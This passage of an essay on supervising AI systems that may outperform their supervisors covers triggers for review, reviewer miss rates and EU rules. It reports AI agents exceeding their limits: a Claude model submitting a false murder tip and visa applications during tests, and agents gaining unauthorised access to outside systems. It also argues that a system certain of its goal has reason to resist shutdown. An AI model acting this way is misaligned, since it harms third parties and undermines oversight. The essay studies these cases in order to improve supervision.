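Copying DeepMind's track in 2026 would have given the forecasters a lower average track error. They deliberately accept some extra error in exchange for consistency, because it is difficult to plan an evacuation around a forecast that jumps every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the lowest overall track error, but its early forecasts swung back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

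Consistency is a weak reason to use a human forecaster, since a program could probably smooth the model's output. A stronger reason is that the human has better evidence. Dan Brown, who heads the center's forecasting operations, points out in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to determine a storm's current structure. A supervisor with better information can catch mistakes that the system cannot, even if the system is more skilled.

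Cangialosi and colleagues also report that the official forecasts of 2025 predicted rapid intensification, a sudden strengthening of a storm, better than the models did. A missed warning can be especially harmful in these cases, and a season's average track error doesn't measure how well forecasts predict them. Newer models may do better.

Forecasters still struggle to know when to overrule the AI. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says nobody knows why such models get a forecast right or wrong. Before Hurricane Isaias struck in October 2026, conventional models initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. A forecaster who followed the conventional models then would have overruled the better forecast.

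The comparison shows that human judgement can make a good system's output less accurate, so the other benefits of supervision have to justify the lost accuracy. It doesn't show what would happen without forecasters, because the official forecast is a blend that already includes AI, and track error measures only part of what people need from a forecast.

### Reasons that do not depend on skill

A system can be very skilled at pursuing the wrong aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people cannot write down exactly what they want, so the goal they give a system is always somewhat off. Suppose a hiring system predicts which applicants will stay longest better than any manager can, and so turns down people who seem likely to have children. A manager who can't match its predictions can still see that the company shouldn't select people this way.

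A mistake rate measured against the system's own goal would miss such cases. If p counts only wrong predictions, the hiring system looks almost perfect, and the condition for supervision seems not to be met. p should instead count every decision that harms people or goes against what they want, though this is much harder to measure. A wrong goal may even be more dangerous in a more skilled system, because the system pursues it more effectively. A system that is certain of its goal also has a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards.

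I think this is the best reason to supervise a system that is better than its supervisor, but it justifies only supervisors who look at the aims and effects of the system's decisions. A person who only repeats the system's calculation, less accurately, would not notice a wrong aim either.

Another reason to supervise such a system is that someone must answer for its decisions. In WFTV's *Artificial intelligence enhances hurricane forecasting, says National Hurricane Center* (2026), Michael Brennan, the center's director, stresses that human forecasters are "the ones making the forecast". If a warning is badly wrong, the public knows whom to ask for an explanation. But accountability doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The head of a hospital can answer for the choice to use a diagnostic system, the evidence behind that choice and the response to failures without reviewing scans.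 Making a junior doctor approve hundreds of diagnoses a day would do little more than provide someone to blame.

People affected by a decision may also have a right to human review. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on individuals. Where it allows such decisions, it sometimes gives people a right to human intervention. In 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that human intervention might become a formality. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between the member states dropped the change.

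The right to have a decision reviewed can be worth having even if the reviewer is less accurate than the system. An applicant who was refused a loan can explain that the records confuse her with someone else, an error the system had no way to detect. She also gets a hearing, which many people value for its own sake. A reviewer may overturn correct refusals, but reviewing only contested decisions keeps the number of these errors fairly low.

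### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires supervision of high-risk AI systems, with no exemption for those that are better than their supervisors. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mostly on what people use it for. Under the European Commission's current text, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, designers must build high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them during use. An AI supervisor alone would therefore not be enough. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

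The article addresses missed mistakes more than false alarms. Providers must enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article has no matching warning about overriding a system that is right, although its requirement that supervisors understand the system's capacities as well as its limitations may help.

Article 14 requires that the supervisor be able to override and stop the system, but it does not generally require a person to check every decision. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that where appropriate the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override itself. Such limits would matter most for a system with a wrong aim and the skill to get around its supervisor.

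The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The article will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Systems in service before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Such systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case if they are intended for public authorities, but a private employer could keep using an older,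 unchanged hiring system without Article 14 ever applying to it.

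## What should set supervision off

Checking every decision takes a lot of resources and produces many false alarms, so most supervisors need a trigger, an observation that switches supervision on or makes it stricter. The table compares five triggers with two policies that don't need one: checking every decision and checking a random sample.

| What gets checked | What this catches | What it is blind to |
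|---|---|---|
| Every decision | Any mistake the supervisor can recognise | Mistakes beyond the supervisor's knowledge, or missed through fatigue |
| A random sample | Frequent mistakes, including confident ones | Nearly every individual mistake |
| High-stakes decisions | Mistakes with an obvious cost | Harm from decisions that looked minor |
| Decisions with low stated confidence | Cases the system finds hard | Confident mistakes |
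| Decisions that fail a sanity check | Contradictions and impossible results | Plausible mistakes |
| Decisions someone complains about | Mistakes that hurt a person who notices | Mistakes in someone's favour, or that nobody sees |
| Decisions resembling a past mistake | Repeats of a known weakness | The first mistake of each kind |

Reviewing a random sample of decisions prevents very little harm. If a system makes 100 harmful mistakes in a million decisions, a 1% sample contains one of them on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. But random sampling doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which cases look suspicious, so its main use is to measure what the other triggers miss, by sampling decisions that none of them flagged.

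### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Stakes and confidence work better together than separately. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, hands a case to a reviewer when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of review. Let q be the probability that the system is wrong in this particular case (p is the average over all cases), L the harm of a mistake and r the cost of a review. The rule is then to hand over if

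qL > r, or equivalently q > r/L

If a review costs €20 and a mistake costs €1,000, the system should hand a case to a reviewer whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%. If a mistake costs €100,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%.

The technical literature usually sets L to 1 and writes c for the cost of handing over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes-or-no questions. With c = 0.2, the system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and hands over everything in between. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary by case, which suits work where some reviews take much longer than others.

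Chow's rule treats a handover as a fixed penalty, but reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer has a probability h of being wrong about the same case, a handover is worthwhile only if (q − h)L > r. Research on learning to defer takes this into account. In this approach, as *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model learns to choose between deciding a case itself and passing it to a later decision-maker.

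The choice of trigger matters most when the system is better than its reviewer. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on the easiest 90% of cases and 60% of the time on the rest, which makes it right 95.1% of the time overall. Its reviewer is right 90% of the time on both kinds and replaces the system's decision with her own. Reviewing every case would lower accuracy to 90%, but reviewing only the hardest 10% would raise it to 98.1%. So a weaker reviewer can be useful if the trigger identifies the hard cases.

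Chow's rule requires knowing q. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems. It also cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the estimates are badly off. Suppose a system puts q at 0.1% when it is really 30%. With the 2% threshold above, the system keeps the case, although a €20 review would have prevented an expected loss of €300. KataGo made this kind of error when it was nearly certain of winning games it was about to lose, and no adjustment of the threshold would have helped much.

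*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a model may be wrong. A case may be ambiguous, for example because the available data don't separate two diagnoses, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A confidence score can reveal ambiguity. Unfamiliar cases, which include readings from broken sensors and inputs designed to mislead, may need a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the model processes it. Because this filter doesn't use the model's confidence, it can stop cases that the model would have got confidently wrong, but it can't catch mistakes on cases that look familiar.

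### The cheapest review policy that is good enough

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, base a review policy on confidence and test how well it works. Their method, READY, is designed to find how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a required level of reliability at the lowest cost.

Their test case is a clinical audit. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or that the data are missing or medically ambiguous, and it states its confidence as a percentage. The policy accepts answers at or above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. If a share s of the answers goes to review, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

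R = (1 − s) × a + s × h′

where a is the accuracy of the accepted answers and h′ is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. A higher threshold sends more cases to review and costs more, so the cheapest policy is the lowest threshold that reaches the target.

The researchers ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits. They used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, aiming five percentage points above the 76% target because a threshold tends to look better on the cases used to choose it. They then tested the threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval was at least 76%. Of the policies they tried across a range of targets, 95% would have qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

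The table gives the results for six of the systems.

| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Accuracy with review | Lower 95% bound | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | Yes |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | Yes |
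| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 about 60% (counting ties as half). Across the 16 systems, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy, so an organisation can't infer it from a benchmark score.

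The exact review shares are less informative than they look. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were right. Qwen still needed nearly twice as much review because it stated its confidence in coarse steps, and the nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold was good enough short of reviewing everything. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

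Even in the half of cases where a system was most confident, 16% to 26% of its answers were wrong, depending on the system. The figures for Sonnet 5 imply that about 16% of the answers its policy accepted without review were wrong. That error rate is compatible with a 76% target, but would be unacceptable if a wrong audit could kill someone.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would succeed 90% of the time, but nobody reviewed the cases. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if the true rate were 68%, whereas GPT-5.4's would need 81%. Reviewers may well do worse than their average here, because the policy sends them the harder cases. The assumption also means that no policy could do better than 90%, and reaching even 85% required sending more than 90% of cases to a human. These agents were less accurate than the assumed reviewers, but with a superhuman system, more review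 could lower reliability.

### Sanity checks

A sanity check tests whether a result is possible, without using the system's confidence. For example, a program can check that a payment doesn't exceed the invoice or that a route doesn't cross a hedge.

Evidence of a mistake is often available well before the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems of cooperating agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a later message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction.

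In one simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A trigger based on the agent's confidence would probably have missed the mistake, since the agent kept reporting that it was waiting, as if nothing were wrong. Checking that the recipient matched the person named in the task would have caught it.

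Something flagged a problem in 31% of the failed runs, but no response removed the error. A sanity check should therefore stop the agent or call a supervisor, since an agent that only receives a warning may carry on. We can't estimate from this study how many false alarms this would cause, because it includes only failed runs, and successful runs may contain contradictions too. Another limitation is that an AI model annotated the runs, reading each one only once.

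### What one visible mistake implies about hidden ones

When an amateur spots an elementary mistake, the supervisor has to decide whether it is an isolated quirk or a sign of something worse. Here a hidden mistake means one that an amateur would not recognise. Suppose there are two possibilities:

- An isolated quirk, with a prior probability of 90%. The system makes hidden mistakes in 1 of 10,000 decisions, and has a 10% chance of making a visible mistake in its first month.
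- A broad weakness, with a prior probability of 10%. The system makes hidden mistakes in 1 of 100 decisions, and has an 80% chance of making a visible mistake in its first month.

A visible mistake then occurs in the first month. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a broad weakness becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

This one mistake raises the expected rate of hidden mistakes from about 1 in 920 decisions to 1 in 210, a factor of 4.4. If supervision is worthwhile only when the system errs more than once in 500 decisions, that increase is enough to trigger it.

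The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumptions | Probability of a broad weakness after the mistake | Increase in the expected hidden rate |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 47% | 4.4 times |
| Broad weaknesses are rarer (prior 1%) | 7% | 4.2 times |
| The supervisor knows only that a visible mistake occurred at some point in ten months | 15% | 1.4 times |
| Both kinds of system are equally likely to make visible mistakes | 10% | None |
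| Both kinds of system make hidden mistakes equally often | 47% | None |

A visible mistake is not evidence of a broad weakness if sound systems make such mistakes just as often, or if visible mistakes are unrelated to hidden ones. A model that miscounts mugs in a photograph may be no worse at law than one that counts them correctly. If the months are independent and the mistake comes after nine months without one, the probability of a broad weakness is only about one in a million, because a broadly weak system would almost certainly have made a visible mistake sooner. An update to the system or a new kind of user, such as KataGo's first attackers, would make those nine months much weaker evidence.

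Repairs can also undermine the inference. A first month without visible mistakes would normally lower the probability of a broad weakness from 10% to 2.4%. But if the developers have trained away only the mistakes that amateurs notice, a broadly weak system might look as clean as a sound one, in which case the probability would stay at 10%.

KataGo had both kinds of weakness. Passing too early was a quirk, and losing rings was part of a broad weakness. Nobody could have told from a single lost game which kind of weakness it showed.

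After a visible mistake, the most useful response is probably a temporary check by an expert. More supervision by amateurs wouldn't help, because they can't see the hidden mistakes. In the example, an expert who reliably recognises hidden mistakes could review 500 decisions. A broadly weak system would make about five hidden mistakes in those decisions, and would have less than a 1% chance of making none. If the expert finds none, the probability that the system is broadly weak falls from 47% to 0.6%, and the extra supervision can stop.

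### Appeals against an AI examiner

Complaints can expose a mistake that every built-in trigger missed, as an AI-run examination at Bar-Ilan University in Israel shows. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes a system that examined 247 students on programs they had written for an operating systems course. One AI agent questioned each student in writing, another graded the code, and a third graded the answers. People did not check every grade, but students could appeal to the teaching assistants within a week.

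Over three exercises, 21 students filed 23 appeals, about one for every 20 graded examinations. The assistants upheld 16, including two only in part. Most appeals were therefore justified, whereas a supervisor who checks everything may raise dozens of false alarms for each real mistake.

Thirteen of the appeals came from the same error. The course staff had supplied a faulty file with the third exercise, and the agent that graded the code deducted points from students for it in 148 of 216 reviews. The staff then added seven points to the code score of every affected student, including those who had not appealed. Since code counted for a quarter of the final grade, the error had lowered their final grades by less than two points each.

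Only about one in eleven affected reviews led to an appeal. If the error had affected only five students, each just as likely to appeal, there would have been a 63% chance of no appeals. If the agent had mistakenly added seven points, few students would probably have objected.

The system had triggers for a distressed student, instructions planted in an answer to manipulate the examiner, hostile demands, and code belonging to someone else. All of them worked in earlier tests, but none went off during the course. The designers had not foreseen that the grader would repeat one wrong deduction in two thirds of its reviews. A program that counted repeated deductions might have detected this before the students did.

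The course instructor checked for cheating by watching a random sample of the examination room video, an average of five minutes from each hour, and found no violation. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody cheated. If the five minutes were a single stretch, a student who looked at a phone for one minute would have had only about a 10% chance of being seen.

### A false tip to the police

Complaints can't set off supervision if the people affected don't know that an AI system has done anything. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The company was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one had a form for tips.

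According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms. A high-stakes trigger built from the same list would have missed the false witness statement about the murder, because the model submitted it through a form.

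Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police on 7 October. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems right for the harm that occurred, but officials did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic did nothing that kept it from reaching a detective.

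Late detection does more harm partly because the system keeps running. Anthropic stopped the automated process only when it discovered the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. A process that submits one harmful form a week would submit about ten in 72 days, but a daily check would usually stop it after the first. *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, a Ukrainian report from izvestia.kiev.ua that cites Bloomberg, says the model also submitted 20 applications for US visas during the tests.

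Delay also makes the harm harder to repair. If the tip had reached investigators, they could have spent those weeks on a false lead or questioned an innocent person, and a correction in October would not have undone that.

Another company's mistake eventually led to the discovery of the false tip. Anthropic began searching its records in July after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan of about 141,000 records found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems but left out a set of records containing a fourth. The company then widened the search to 481 million records. A cheap scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million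 of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those, finding no further case as serious as the first four. The false tip, which Anthropic considers much less serious, did not come to light until 28 September.

Anthropic has since built tools to detect and block such actions automatically. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, it has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. A less drastic option would be to require approval before a model submits anything to an outside website. That would raise many false alarms over harmless forms, but a false alarm during a test causes little more than a delay.

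## How often human supervisors miss mistakes

Even when a trigger sends a case to a supervisor, the supervisor may still approve a mistake. People's miss rates range from 7% in an easy laboratory search to as much as 95% in airport baggage screening. Four mechanisms explain most of the misses, and they need different remedies.

### Four reasons people miss mistakes

People miss more signals the longer they watch for them. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for brief, occasional signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that he found a robust drop in detection after the first half hour. A break, an interruption such as a phone call, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the drop, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez,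 Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause. Some think people become worse at telling signals from noise, while others think they become more reluctant to report a signal. If the cause is reluctance, false alarms fall as misses rise, and a supervisor could catch some of the mistakes they would otherwise miss by objecting more readily.

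People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this effect from declining attention because the signals in vigilance studies disappear quickly, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A radiologist can therefore miss a rare cancer even in the first minutes of a shift and with plenty of time to look. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity is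 probably not the only cause.

Automation bias can occur only when a machine makes a recommendation. A reviewer who would have judged a case correctly without the machine may accept its wrong advice, or fail to act because it raised no alert.

Finally, a reviewer may be alert and suspicious but unable to understand the work in the time available. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two sets of 41 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

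The mechanisms often occur together, but an organisation can test for each.

| Cause of misses | What makes it worse | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Declining attention | Long periods of watching | Compare the first half hour with later ones at the same mistake rate |
| Rare mistakes | A low mistake rate | Vary the mistake rate and keep the length of the shift the same |
| Automation bias | A recommendation that the reviewer trusts | Give some reviewers wrong advice and others none |
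| Too little time or knowledge | Long or unfamiliar work | Allow more time, or bring in an expert |

### Why a better system can get worse supervision

Supervisors can miss a larger share of a system's mistakes as the system improves, because the mistakes become rarer and supervisors have more reason to trust it. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI system makes a confident prediction.

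Supervision can get worse without causing more harm if mistakes become rare enough. At the target frequencies and miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, people searching 10,000 images would miss 350 of 5,000 targets at the higher frequency and 30 of 100 at the lower one. Making targets 50 times rarer would therefore make misses only about 12 times rarer. Anyone who assumed that the miss rate would stay at 7% would expect only seven misses at the lower frequency.

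The number of missed mistakes goes up only if the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the mistake rate falls. For example, if the mistake rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while the miss rate rises from 20% to 50%, the number of missed mistakes per 10,000 decisions increases from 20 to 25. But the miss rate can't exceed 100%, so in this example, if the new system made less than a fifth as many mistakes as the old one, fewer would be missed even if the supervisor caught none.

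### The price of attention

Keeping reviewers attentive also becomes more expensive. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), in which the pay needed for careful review rises sharply as mistakes grow rarer. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

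In the model, an employer can see whether a result is correct but not how carefully the reviewer checked it. A lazy reviewer approves everything and is right whenever the AI system is right. Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer the equivalent of €1 per decision and catches 80% of mistakes, and the employer pays a bonus for every correct result. If the system errs in 5% of decisions, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 0.05 × 0.8, or four percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €25 to make checking worthwhile. If the system errs in 0.1% of decisions, the bonus must be at least €1,250, and the employer has to pay it for almost every decision because almost every result is correct.

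Yin and colleagues prove that the expected payment under such a scheme grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More complicated schemes might slow the growth, but the cost of any scheme that depends only on the accuracy of the results grows without limit as p approaches zero. The employer could save money by fining reviewers for missed mistakes instead, but the model rules out negative pay, and few employees would accept a fine of €1,250.

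Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes. The employer could deliberately make 5% of the system's outputs wrong and pay the reviewer €25 for each planted mistake they correct. Checking would again be worth €1 per decision to the reviewer, and the bonuses would cost the employer about the same, however rarely the system erred on its own. The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted mistakes without checking. It also has not been tested with real reviewers, since the study used real survey and protein data but simulated the reviewers' behaviour.

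The problem is probably smaller among professionals who care about their work than in the model, whose reviewers care only about money and effort. But even conscientious people have limited time, and checking output that is almost always correct is a poor use of it. According to Wharton's summary, an organisation might rationally rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, delay adopting it, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

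### Programmers who check an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch mistakes in programs written by an AI agent. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. Each round included one correct program, one with a visible failure that made automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program.

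The participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, a miss rate of 61%. In 34 (79%) of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so an employer could not have used it to identify the programs that needed further review. Time spent was more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

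In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of these the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to resolve it.

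The success rate varied a lot between tasks, people and situations.

| Situation | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 (27.8%) |
| Second round | 18 of 35 (51.4%) |
| Directly after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then one correct task | 1 of 11 (9.1%) |
| Beginners (6 people) | 16.7% |
| Intermediate programmers (23 people) | 39.1% |
| Advanced programmers (7 people) | 57.1% |
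| Hardest task | 8% |
| Easiest task | 75% |

Participants saw the results of their first three programs before the second round. They did not check more often afterwards, but they targeted their checks better and interpreted the evidence better. The improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, though it could come from practice as well as from the feedback.

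The data do not establish that a visible failure makes people careful for exactly one task. The 9.1% figure comes from only 11 tasks by six people, and participants resolved about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (38.9%) as after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive. Because of the differences between tasks, the overall miss rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

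Participants seem to have missed these defects mainly because they trusted the passing checks too much and understood too little about what could go wrong. Rarity can't explain the misses, because four of every six programs were defective. Declining attention is also unlikely to explain them, since participants did better in the second round. Misses might be more common in ordinary work, where defects are rarer and programs longer. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check serious work more carefully.

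### People who check a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants could watch and correct the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer.

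In the second study, participants judged the agent's finished answers using three different summaries. They spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with a different set of tasks, and each set included only two wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can make this error more likely because it shows a sensible plan but hides the step that went wrong.

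For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and compared it with the agent's ordinary log. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new interface and 72.9% with the log. They also found errors faster with the new interface, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

But the new interface doesn't seem to have helped them catch more mistakes. Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, a miss rate of 46%, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the log. One likely reason is that the interface relied on the agent's own log, showing a green tick whenever the log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was wrong.

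### Cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested automation bias more directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer.

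Kahn and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 3.9% for the cadets (20 of 516 trials) and 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). These are not miss rates, because the denominators seem to include every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice was correct and there was no mistake to miss. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect about 524 such trials for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, close to the reported totals.

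A separate analysis uses only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores. In this analysis, the rate of following wrong advice was 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The cadets' rate was still less than half the public's, but both rates are about twice the headline figures. Even these higher rates include only people who changed their answer to match the advice, and leave out anyone whose first answer was already wrong.

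The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after several years of rapid progress in AI. The public also had more reason to take advice, because they got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%. The cadets' response to testing is more convincing evidence of good judgement. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was said to have been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while this made almost no difference to the public.

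Supervisors can also trust a system too little. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of several hundred radiologists and an AI tool that outperformed about three quarters of them. Radiologists with access to the tool did no better on average than those without it, partly because they gave its predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attribute such behaviour mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical of AI could therefore make their decisions worse, even if it reduced automation bias.

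### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that such rules can do harm. They rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Requiring a human supervisor therefore offers little protection, but it may make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and let an agency adopt it without having to defend it on its merits. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the supervisor.

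The studies above support Green's claim that supervision is unreliable, but they don't show that it is useless. A supervisor who resolves 39% of silent defects is better than none if the supervision costs little and raises few false alarms. Green's argument is strongest if the rule changes which systems agencies adopt. If supervisors miss 60% of mistakes, an agency that accepts a system that makes twice as many mistakes as another because a person will check it has 20% more undetected mistakes than if it had used the better system unsupervised. Finding out how often this happens requires studying agencies rather than running experiments on reviewers.

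Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned supervision works, before the public reviews and approves the decision. This seems right to the extent that agencies can measure how well their supervisors do. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no maximum miss rate, so an organisation could have a supervisor without knowing whether they catch any mistakes.

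### What makes supervisors better

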